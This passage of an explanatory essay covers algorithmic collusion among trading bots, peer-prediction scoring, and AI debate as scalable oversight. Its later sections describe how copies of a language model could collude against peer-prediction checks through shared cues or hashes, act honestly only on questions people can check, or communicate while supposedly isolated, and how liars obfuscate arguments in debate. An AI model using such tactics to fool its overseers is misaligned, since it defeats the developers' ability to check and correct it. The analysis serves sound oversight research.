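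Developers have tried several remedies. Flashbots moved the bidding for position into a separate auction, which reduced congestion but passes much of the profit to block producers instead of returning it to customers. Private channels hide orders from the public queue, but customers must trust whoever runs the channel. Some exchanges use batch auctions, in which everyone trades at the same price, so the sequence of orders doesn't matter. Others encrypt orders until their sequence is fixed. Like the sealed bids in a deferred revelation auction, this depends on a cryptographic assumption.

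The bots are vulnerable too. US prosecutors charged two brothers in 2024 with taking about $25 million from sandwich bots in around 12 seconds. According to the indictment, the brothers sent bait transactions that the bots tried to exploit, then rearranged the block so that the bots bought the tokens but could not sell them. Like a spoofer's order, the bait misled programs that treated other people's orders as sincere. A trial in 2025 ended without a verdict.

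### How trading less can pay

Traders who know something about an asset's value can gain by colluding, as the bidding agents in advertising auctions did by keeping bids low. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies how learning algorithms might come to collude on an exchange. In the simulated market, a few speculators know the asset's value, while noise traders buy or sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price. Another group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is low and selling when it is high. The asset expires after one period, and a new one replaces it.

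Speculators who buy more push the price up and reduce everyone's profit. Suppose the asset usually trades at $100, two speculators know it is worth $112, and the price rises by $1 for every unit ordered. Ignoring noise, Dou and colleagues' formulas give the orders in the first two rows of the table. The third row shows the most profitable way for one speculator to deviate from the orders in the second row.

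| | Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | $108 | $16 and $16 |
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | $106 | $18 and $18 |
| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | $107.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

Holding back also leaves the price further from the asset's real value, so everyone else learns less from it. In the full model, the market maker keeps re-estimating how strongly the price should respond to orders.

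Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with two Q-learning programs, which were more elaborate versions of the trial-and-error learners that Banchio and Skrzypacz used. Each program had access to the asset's current value and the previous asset's value and price. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, yet they earned more than competitive profits under a wide range of conditions, in two different ways.

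### Collusion through punishment

When there are few noise traders, the last price shows whether both speculating programs held back. If the asset was worth $112, a price of only about $106 means both did, while a price of $107.50 means one of them probably traded more aggressively. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one, so when one stops holding back, a period of competition follows.

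In the example, defecting gains $2.25 immediately, and each later period of competition costs $2. Dou and colleagues' programs count a dollar in the next period as 95 cents now. One period of punishment therefore costs $1.90 in present value, which is too little to deter defection, but two periods cost about $3.71, which is enough.

The programs reached this pattern without reasoning about each other. Early in training, when both experimented often, aggressive trading earned the most. As experiments became rarer, both traded aggressively and their profits fell. Both then learned from occasional experiments that cautious trading did better after moderate price moves. Their caution kept price moves moderate, which led to more caution. After large price moves, aggressive trading was still the best response, and it served as an unintended punishment.

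This route requires prices that reveal how the speculators traded. It fails if noise traders are too active, because their random orders might then explain a high price. It also fails if too few investors ignore news. Speculators then have to trade so cautiously to avoid revealing what they know that the price is weak evidence of whether any of them deviated from the shared strategy.

### Collusion through learning errors

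Where punishment failed, the programs usually still earned more than competitive profits, because they misjudged aggressive trading. Larger orders produce larger swings in profit. In the example, if noise traders buy 10 units, the price rises above the asset's value, and each speculator loses $24 if both ordered 4 units, but $12 if both ordered 3. If noise traders instead sell 10 units, each speculator earns $56 if both ordered 4 units and $48 if both ordered 3.

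A program that has a run of bad luck with large orders lowers its estimate of what they earn and stops placing them. It then gets almost no new evidence about them, so the estimate stays too low. After a run of good luck, the estimate is too high, but the program keeps placing large orders and their average results correct it. Because only the underestimates last, both programs end up trading cautiously, and each profits from the other's mistake.

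Dou and colleagues call the two routes collusion through "artificial intelligence" and through "artificial stupidity". Only the first counts as collusion under a definition that requires punishment, but both make prices less accurate and trading more expensive for others. Researchers studying Q-learners in auctions have also disagreed about whether poor learning counts as collusion.

According to the March 2025 version of Dou and colleagues' paper, programs that punish each other make most of their extra profit from the investors who ignore news, while programs that learn badly make theirs from noise traders.

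Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied Q-learning programs as market makers, which quote prices to customers who may be better informed. The programs learned to protect themselves against better-informed customers, as theory predicts, but they also charged more than competitive prices. The markup shrank as the number of market makers grew. As Dou and colleagues point out, these programs kept no record of past prices. They therefore could not have punished one another, so their markups must come from the way they learned.

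### What greater capability removes

Better learning should eliminate the errors that keep programs from trading aggressively. Dou and colleagues found that these errors produced larger profits when programs gave more weight to recent results, which makes the programs more sensitive to luck. A program would correct its estimate of how profitable large orders are if it kept longer records, tested those orders more often, or calculated what they would have earned.

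More capable programs could still punish each other. When Dou and colleagues gave their programs a longer memory of prices and orders, collusion through punishment became stronger and more profitable. Placing more value on future profits also increased collusion through punishment, but it made little difference to collusion through learning errors. More speculators in the market reduced both kinds of collusion.

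In the March version, Dou and colleagues doubt that traders would adopt better algorithms to exploit rivals that learn badly, because the others would have to follow and all would end up with minimal profits. That argument seems weak, because it requires every firm to forgo an immediate gain for the sake of the group. In the example, a firm that breaks ranks earns $20.25 instead of $18, and rivals that learn slowly may take a long time to respond. Trading firms already spend heavily to gain a few millionths of a second over each other, and they have reasons unrelated to collusion to improve their software.

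Shared software could have a more lasting effect. Dou and colleagues gave all their speculators the same algorithm with the same settings. They write that this uniformity helps both kinds of collusion but is not essential to either. Firms that build on the same few AI models might reach similar strategies without dealing with one another.

### Real markets and their regulators

Courts and regulators have documented spoofing and benchmark manipulation in real markets, and researchers have measured speed races and transaction reordering in trading records. The evidence for learned collusion between trading algorithms is weaker. The programs that Dou and colleagues trained needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on their strategies. At one trade a second, day and night, that would take from about eight months to 1,600 years. The same behaviour could still arise in practice,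 because trading firms often train algorithms in simulated markets first, but a firm's simulator would have to include rivals that learn in the same way.

Human traders have coordinated without an obvious agreement. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. Many dealers narrowed the gap soon after newspapers reported the finding.

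Aaron Brown objects to calling the algorithms' behaviour collusion. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, a 2025 opinion article, he argues that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves say that their programs have no agreement, communication or intent. His point about the word is fair, and it also matters legally. Competition authorities generally look for communication or shared intent, so behaviour that raises other investors' costs without either may fall outside the law.

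According to Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission until January 2025, said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or knowing it. It added that a model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

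Such warnings have not yet led to much regulation aimed at learned collusion. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, although it mainly concerned conflicts of interest between firms and their customers. A supervisor with access to firms' programs could at least distinguish the two routes to collusion by feeding the programs false price histories in a simulator. Programs that punish would trade more aggressively after an unusually large price move, while programs that had only learned badly would remain cautious.

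## Peer prediction among reviewers

A proper scoring rule scores reports against an outcome, but for many questions, such as the true quality of a restaurant, an essay or a grant proposal, no outcome is ever observed. Peer prediction instead pays reviewers according to how their reports compare with one another. Honesty is then a reviewer's best choice if the others are honest too, but the same payments usually allow other equilibria, and in some of them reviewers earn more without examining anything. Reviewers can calculate what those equilibria pay with simple arithmetic, but it is hard to get everyone to play the same one.

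### Turning a report into a forecast

Paying reviewers simply for agreeing would discourage them from reporting unusual opinions. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of its buyers and a bad one 45%. A buyer who dislikes it should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it, so a buyer paid for agreeing will claim to have liked it.

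The peer-prediction method treats each report as a forecast of another reviewer's report. The operator calculates that "disliked" implies a 54% chance that the other reviewer liked the product, and "liked" implies 71%. The operator then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against the other reviewer's report. A buyer who disliked the product believes the chance is 54%, so they want the operator to score that forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest report has an expected score of −0.69, compared with −0.75 for the false one. The buyer doesn't have to calculate anything, provided they trust the operator to do so.

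The buyers could do better by all saying "liked", whether or not they did. Each would then score −0.34, the score for a 71% forecast of something certain, while honest buyers average −0.63. No buyer would gain by deviating, because a lone "disliked" would score −0.62. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could collude. They suggest making each reviewer fund someone else's payment, so that the whole group cannot gain at once, and choosing the comparisons at random after the reports are in. They also suggest calling in an outside expert when ratings look suspicious.

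A reviewer may also know something about the other reviewer that the operator doesn't. An economist on a grant panel might have a good idea of what the computer scientists will think of a proposal, and report that instead of their own opinion. Miller and colleagues recommend asking for separate ratings on each relevant dimension. Where those ratings don't capture everything relevant, they rely partly on the reviewer's limits. To tell whether a false report would raise or lower their score, a reviewer would need enough computing power, the history of everyone's past ratings, and the name of the reviewer they will be compared with. Software with access to public ratings could provide the first two.

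### Prelec's two questions

The operator in this method must know in advance how reviewers' opinions are related. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes how to avoid this requirement by asking the participants themselves or by having each of them answer several similar questions.

Drazen Prelec took the first route in 2004 with the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. Respondents are paid for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

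Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, A and B, and each respondent independently sees the right one with probability 0.8. If A is right, about 80% of honest respondents say A. But those who saw A expect 68% of the others to say A, and those who saw B expect 32%, so the average prediction is about 61%. A is therefore surprisingly common compared with the average prediction. Someone who saw A thinks A is probably right, so they expect A to earn the bonus.

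Dasgupta and Ghosh write in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) that the guarantee requires the number of respondents to grow without limit, which is too expensive when a platform needs thousands of separate judgements. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed a version for small groups, but in that version everyone can earn the maximum by always giving the same answer.

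### Paying for surprising agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh use several tasks to detect empty agreement. For each shared task, a reviewer's payment is

(agreement on the shared task) − (agreement across different tasks).

The second term compares one reviewer's answer on one task with the other reviewer's answer on a different task. Two reviewers who always say "good" agree even across different tasks, so the two terms cancel.

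Suppose each task has two equally likely answers, and each of two reviewers sees the right one with probability 0.8. If both are honest, they agree on a shared task when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. On different tasks they agree half the time. The last row of the table concerns an irrelevant cue, such as whether an essay has an odd or even number of words.

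| What the reviewers do | Agreement on the shared task | Agreement across tasks | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| One is honest, the other tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both always give the same answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both report a cue that they see identically, split half and half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In general, honest reviewers with accuracy p earn 2(2p − 1)² × h(1 − h), where h is the share of tasks whose right answer is "good". More accurate reviewers earn more, so reviewers have a reason to make an effort. The payment shrinks when nearly all the answers are the same. If 90% of the essays are good, honest reviewers with 80% accuracy earn only 0.065, and the operator has to scale up the payments to make careful reading worthwhile.

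When there are more than two possible answers, reviewers can earn more by merging two of them than by reporting honestly. Suppose half of a set of photos show leopards, which reviewers always recognize, and half show monkeys or apes, which they often confuse. When one reviewer says "monkey", the other says "monkey" 60% of the time and "ape" 40%. When one says "ape", the percentages are reversed. Honest reviewers agree with probability 0.8 on the same photo and 0.375 on different photos, so they earn 0.8 − 0.375 = 0.425. If both call every monkey and ape a monkey, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

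*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) removes this gain by changing what counts as agreement. Under its Correlated Agreement rule, two answers match if seeing one makes the other more likely than usual. "Monkey" and "ape" now match, so honest reviewers also earn 0.5. Reviewers who blur the two still earn as much as honest ones, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than before. No strategy based on what reviewers see in the photos earns more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the photos earns strictly less.

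The original rule's guarantee requires one reviewer's answer to make every different answer from another reviewer less likely, and this condition often fails in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments by students on 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. The condition held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. If one student gives an essay 2 out of 5, for example, both a 2 and a 3 become more likely from the next student. With enough tasks, the operator can estimate these patterns from the reports.

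### A cue that has nothing to do with quality

Following the cue in the last row of the table earns each reviewer almost three times as much as honesty. It is also an equilibrium, because a reviewer who is honest while the other follows the cue earns nothing. An imperfect half-and-half cue still earns the reviewers more than honesty if they read it the same way more than 68% of the time, even before counting the effort they save.

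The difficulty is that both reviewers must choose the same cue and the same code. If one takes an odd number of words to mean "good" and the other takes it to mean "bad", they never agree and each loses 0.5. If they have no way to settle on a code, following the cue earns zero on average. Once there is a convention, a reviewer can benefit from following it without being sure that the other will. If the other follows it with probability q and is otherwise honest, following the cue earns 0.5q and honesty earns 0.18(1 − q), so following the cue is better when q is above about 26%.

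Designers have tried to make such conventions hard to establish. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that reviewers don't know whom they are paired with and therefore cannot collude. Shnayder and colleagues shuffle the tasks separately for each reviewer, which defeats a plan such as "say good on the first task and bad on the second". But shuffling doesn't hide the contents of an essay, so reviewers can still coordinate using a cue based on those contents.

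Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that no redesign of the payments can rule this out. Their theorem covers any mechanism that uses only the participants' reports, works for groups of three or more and needs no advance knowledge of how opinions are related. Such a mechanism cannot distinguish which signal people are reporting. Suppose it can elicit two kinds of signal and pays more for the first. If the designer wants the second, everyone still does better by reporting the first. If it pays the same for both, everyone does better by reporting the one that takes less effort, and glancing at an essay's length takes less effort than reading it.

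Students could coordinate on formatting or grammatical errors, restaurant reviewers on the décor, and film reviewers on the trailer. Gao and colleagues add that reviewers can create an evenly split cue by hashing the item's description, as some commitment schemes hash a bid. This would be awkward for people, but a program can do it instantly if it uses the same code as its partner.

### Occasional checks against the truth

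Gao and colleagues' remedy is to have a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, review a random sample of the items. A reviewer whose item is in the sample earns a payment for agreeing with the trusted evaluator, and everyone else gets a fixed amount. Other reviewers' reports no longer affect a reviewer's payment, so honesty is the best strategy if checks are frequent enough.

Gao and colleagues proved that, for all the mechanisms of this kind they knew of, using peer prediction on the unchecked items never reduces the number of checks needed and can raise it. In the example, suppose the trusted evaluator is always right, the reviewer is paid by the same formula on a checked task, and the effort of careful reviewing is equivalent to losing 0.03 in payment. On a checked task, an honest reviewer earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and one who follows the cue earns zero.

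- With a fixed payment for unchecked tasks, honesty is worthwhile if the chance of a check, p, satisfies 0.3p > 0.03. Checking a little over 10% of tasks is enough.
- With peer prediction for unchecked tasks, honest reviewers average 0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03, and those who follow the cue average 0.5(1 − p). Honesty pays the group more only if the operator checks over 56% of tasks. Persuading a single reviewer to abandon the cue while the others follow it takes more than 66%.

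Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale required. They also proved that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium of their own mechanism if each task has even a tiny chance of going to a trusted reviewer. But in their model, reviewers who make no effort can only guess independently or repeat an answer, which earns nothing, so a small chance of a check is enough to make them change strategy. If reviewers can earn 0.5 by following a shared cue, the chance must be much larger. Gao and colleagues count only checks in their comparison and treat payments as free, which suits grades and points better than wages.

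### Human reviewers

Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. In 2014 Gao, Andrew Mao and colleagues had participants play a repeated peer-prediction game online, and the players coordinated on uninformative reports. Most players were honest when their payment did not depend on peer prediction, so the mechanism seems to have led them to misreport. A study published the same year by Boi Faltings and colleagues found no such problem. Shnayder and colleagues point out that Faltings's participants had many answers to choose from, which makes it harder to coordinate on an uninformative one.

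Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also cite two earlier studies in which people reported truthfully, including a survey by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec that asked psychologists about questionable research practices. Respondents who answer a survey once, alone, have little opportunity to develop a convention, much less than players who meet repeatedly and see their payments. Checks have worked better in practice than the laboratory results suggest peer prediction would. According to the same paper, a system that rewarded only agreement with trusted graders worked well over three years in a large class.

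### Training language models on peer prediction

Developers face the same problem as reviewers when they train a language model on questions they cannot answer themselves. They often have another model judge the answers, but a weak judge may reward a persuasive falsehood. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested peer prediction as an alternative, using models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters and questions from 85 domains.

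Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with another participant's answer in view. The second participant's score is

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

A participant therefore scores well if its answer helps the expert predict what the others wrote. The expert never has to decide who is right. The idea is that a well-informed answer can help predict less informed participants' mistakes, while a poorly informed answer helps little in predicting a better one.

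Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to be deceptive, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had 135 million parameters and no special training. The same training worked less well with a model as judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. In a separate comparison, judges did worse than random guessing at recognising honesty in deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times, and resisted deception better as the gap widened.

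These results are encouraging for a developer who worries that one model will deceive a weaker one. They are less informative about models that coordinate. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the highest-reward equilibrium, but in their proof a dishonest participant can only alter its own private answer. The proof assumes that participants have no second signal to report, an assumption that Gao and colleagues criticised. A further theorem allows participants to have different beliefs, provided the pools of participants and experts are large and representative, but it doesn't include a shared second signal either.

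Reporting a shared cue would earn an especially high score under this rule. If there are two equally likely answers, each participant is right 80% of the time, and the expert has learned the pattern, honest participants average 0.07. Participants who both report the same cue, which gives each answer half the time, average 0.69, about ten times as much. With free-text answers, the cue might be an unusual phrase that depends on the question. Given one answer containing the phrase, the expert could easily predict it in the other.

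In 2024 Yuxuan Lu and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a method that uses language models to score written reviews of machine-learning papers. One version gives credit only for information that the paper's abstract does not reveal, which removes the reward for a review based on the abstract alone. But this works only for cues the designer has anticipated, so reviewers could still earn credit by basing their reports on a hash of the full text.

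### Reviewers with the same weights

Copies of one model may already share a convention that people would have to find. Two copies given the same essay and instructions are likely to notice the same features and resolve an ambiguity the same way. A copy deciding whether to follow a cue can also expect its partner to reason similarly, which could easily put q above the 26% in the earlier example. Hiding the pairings gives no protection if every possible partner is a copy.

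Copies of a model can defeat the mechanism unintentionally. Suppose two copies always have the same first impression, which is right 80% of the time, while careful work always finds the right answer. They agree on every shared task and earn 0.5 whether both work carefully or both give their first impressions, but first impressions take less effort. If only one works carefully, they agree 80% of the time and it earns 0.3, so correcting shared mistakes lowers its payment. Models from different developers would share fewer mistakes, but similar training data could still give them many in common.

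Training could strengthen such habits, as it did for the bidding programs that learned to keep prices low without exchanging messages. In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues use four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and keep the answers that best predict the other copies' answers. If the copies shared a quirk that varied with the question, this selection would favour the quirk along with the truth. The headline results show that truthful answers prevailed from a deceptive starting point, but they don't measure whether longer training would favour such a quirk.

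A designer who relies on keeping agents separate also has to make sure that they really are separate. In August 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. Agents that can exchange even one message can agree on what a cue means, and without that agreement using the cue would be risky.

Checking reviewers against trusted answers remains effective in all these cases, because a reviewer cannot improve its agreement with a trusted answer by coordinating with other reviewers. These checks require questions that someone can answer reliably, and models that cannot tell which questions those are. A model that could tell might work honestly on the questions people can check and follow a cue on the rest, which are the ones developers wanted peer prediction for. Developers could instead have models debate those remaining questions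 before a judge, although debate depends on computational limits of its own.

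## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

Debate rewards each AI system for defeating the other, unlike peer prediction, which rewards reviewers for matching one another. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer. Two systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and the systems improve by playing it many times.

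"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first system says the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to check that claim, rather than everything about Alaska and Bali.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the honest side wins when both play as well as possible, and training should push both systems towards honesty. In a small test, two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a weak classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw only six pixels.

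### What the judge can decide

Irving and his co-authors proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their example is counting primes. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. That debater must also say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 up to 500 and 73 above it, so if the two figures given add up to 169, at least one is wrong. The honest opponent names a wrong half, the dishonest debater must split that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds the dispute is over a single number, such as 999. The judge, who until then has only had to check sums, tests whether 999 is prime and finds that it is 27 × 37.

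For numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, the debate takes about 200 rounds, which is still easy for the judge. But the honest debater has to know the true count for every range in dispute, and the best method that Irving and his co-authors cite would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Under the same assumption, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one debater writes down the result of every operation in a calculation, and the opponent points to one that is wrong. If there are a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed operation and three for its inputs and output. In Azar's rational proof, a client who picked an operation at random would have a one in a million chance of hitting the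 same error.

### Obfuscated arguments

An opponent helps the judge only if it can find the error in the other side's argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to find.

Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false but doesn't know which step is wrong, and can say only that each has a 0.1% chance of being the error. If the judge checks one step, the liar gets caught on average once in 1,000 debates.

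For example, a fast test can show that a number of several hundred digits is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who claims the number is prime can divide the possible factors into two ranges and claim that neither contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can make both claims without knowing which is false, so the lie takes almost no computation.

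The judge can't always side with the sceptic, because a dishonest debater can raise the same vague doubt about a long argument that is correct. Checking a few steps is unlikely to expose a flawed argument, since almost all of its steps are right. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater might explain that factoring is hard and that failing to name the error therefore proves little. But they believed they could build dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones for every physics question they had studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues from it, and repeats. Two of the honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at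 least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim.

Even if lies are rarely caught, a huge penalty for those that are could make lying worse than honesty on average. But a system in training would receive the penalty only about once in 1,000 debates, so it would learn very slowly.

Most mechanisms in earlier sections rely on the liar's computational limits, but in debate the honest side's limits are the problem. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only claims that the honest debater could verify with its own resources. This excludes a lot of expert knowledge, since experts are often justifiably confident for reasons they cannot explain step by step to a layperson.

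### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prevent obfuscation by making the debater write out the whole argument:

1. The first debater carries out the task and records every step in a form that a person could check.
2. The opponent accepts the record or points to one wrong step.
3. The judge checks only that step.

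An honest opponent can find an error by going through the record from beginning to end. If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, whichever side it argues, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgments regardless of T. The guarantee holds even if the liar has unlimited computing power, because the false step has to appear in the record. In the factoring example, the liar would have to record a check of every possible factor, which would make the record far too long.

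People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose the task is to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. For each study, the first debater states the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it, say 75%. The debaters then generate a random number that neither controls and use it to decide whether the record treats the study as flawed. If the opponent objects to the 75%, the judge asks a number of people and compares the share who find a clear flaw with that figure.

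Small errors in these probabilities can add up. Over 10,000 steps, an error of 0.01 percentage points in each could change the conclusion completely. The theorem therefore requires that if no judgment's probability shifts by more than δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times δ. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, T. For 10,000 steps, K must be well below 100. The honest side's work grows with K² × T log T. The honest side wins at least 60% of these debates, and the judge can get a more reliable verdict by repeating the debate and taking the majority.

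The theorems define the right answer as what people would say, so they don't protect against a liar who can talk people into a wrong judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how to handle judges who make systematic mistakes.

The written record is also a serious restriction. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach an answer by a short calculation, but the version a human could check may be too long to produce. The debaters could split such an argument into subclaims and examine only a few, but then a liar can hide the error again. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that also use outside judgments but have a single prover and no opponent.

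### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting arguments, but no longer require the opponent to find the error. One system, the prover, answers the question. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities, starting with one for the original claim. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
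2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is to be true.
3. If these imply a different probability for the current claim, the prover gains if it named the right direction and loses if it named the wrong one. The estimator's payoff is the reverse.
4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

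Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the original claim by saying that exactly one subclaim is false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator's error is at most about one percentage point. The prover's reward depends on the size of these errors, so obfuscation increases its reward very little.

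A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a true claim by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. Someone would have to discredit a quarter of these favorable studies to overturn the majority, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion fail every time if the errors never coincide.

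Stability also determines how quickly training works. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. If the debaters reach the 1,000 steps of the earlier argument through three rounds of ten subclaims, training needs about 1,000 debates when ρ = 10, which is no better than random spot checks, but only about eight when ρ = 2. Mathematical proofs typically depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to a proof-checking program and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence.

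Whether a more capable liar breaks the guarantee depends on its role. An honest prover wins on average against an estimator of any size if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim. But an honest estimator needs more computing power than a dishonest prover, so the theorem doesn't cover a prover that outclasses the estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the required difference as small, but their bound multiplies the prover's computation by a factor that includes q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That part alone is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. Developers can make it less likely that the prover outclasses the estimator by using the same model in both roles and giving the estimator more time.

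The protocol is designed to fail safely. The estimator can still defeat false arguments that are unstable, but true arguments also lose if the prover can't find a stable way to make them. The guarantees concern average rewards, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong.

The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but it constructs one by a procedure that needs the right answers, so it doesn't show that training would find one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained systems to play prover-estimator games and found that they settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper containing the proof was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

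### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments often used questions about a long passage that the debaters could read and the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that in two earlier studies, one- or two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models did help judges who could not see the passage. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when the judge was a weaker model that had all the information. Debate may therefore have helped judges who could not see the passage partly because debaters quoted evidence from it.

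In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model being overseen grows. They had many pairs of models play four games, including debate, and gave each model an Elo score, as in chess, for its skill in each role. As models' general ability increased, they became better judges on three of four sets of questions, but their scores as debaters stayed about the same.

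Engels and colleagues estimated how well a chain of models, each checking the next, could oversee a much stronger one. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 10 times out of 11, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate. The rates for the other three games, which involved finding a hidden player, finding a backdoor in code and containing an AI that tries to escape, were between 9.4% and 13.5%. But a judge who guesses is right in half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance, and the estimate approaches 50% as the gap widens. These figures come from lines fitted to the game results, not from tests of such a chain.

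More recent experiments suggest that debate can help even when the gap is large. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a problem and defend its solution, while the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge who could see the problem and the solution decided whether the solution was correct. The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only the model that proposed the solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The last column of the table shows how many points debate added to a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

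| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |

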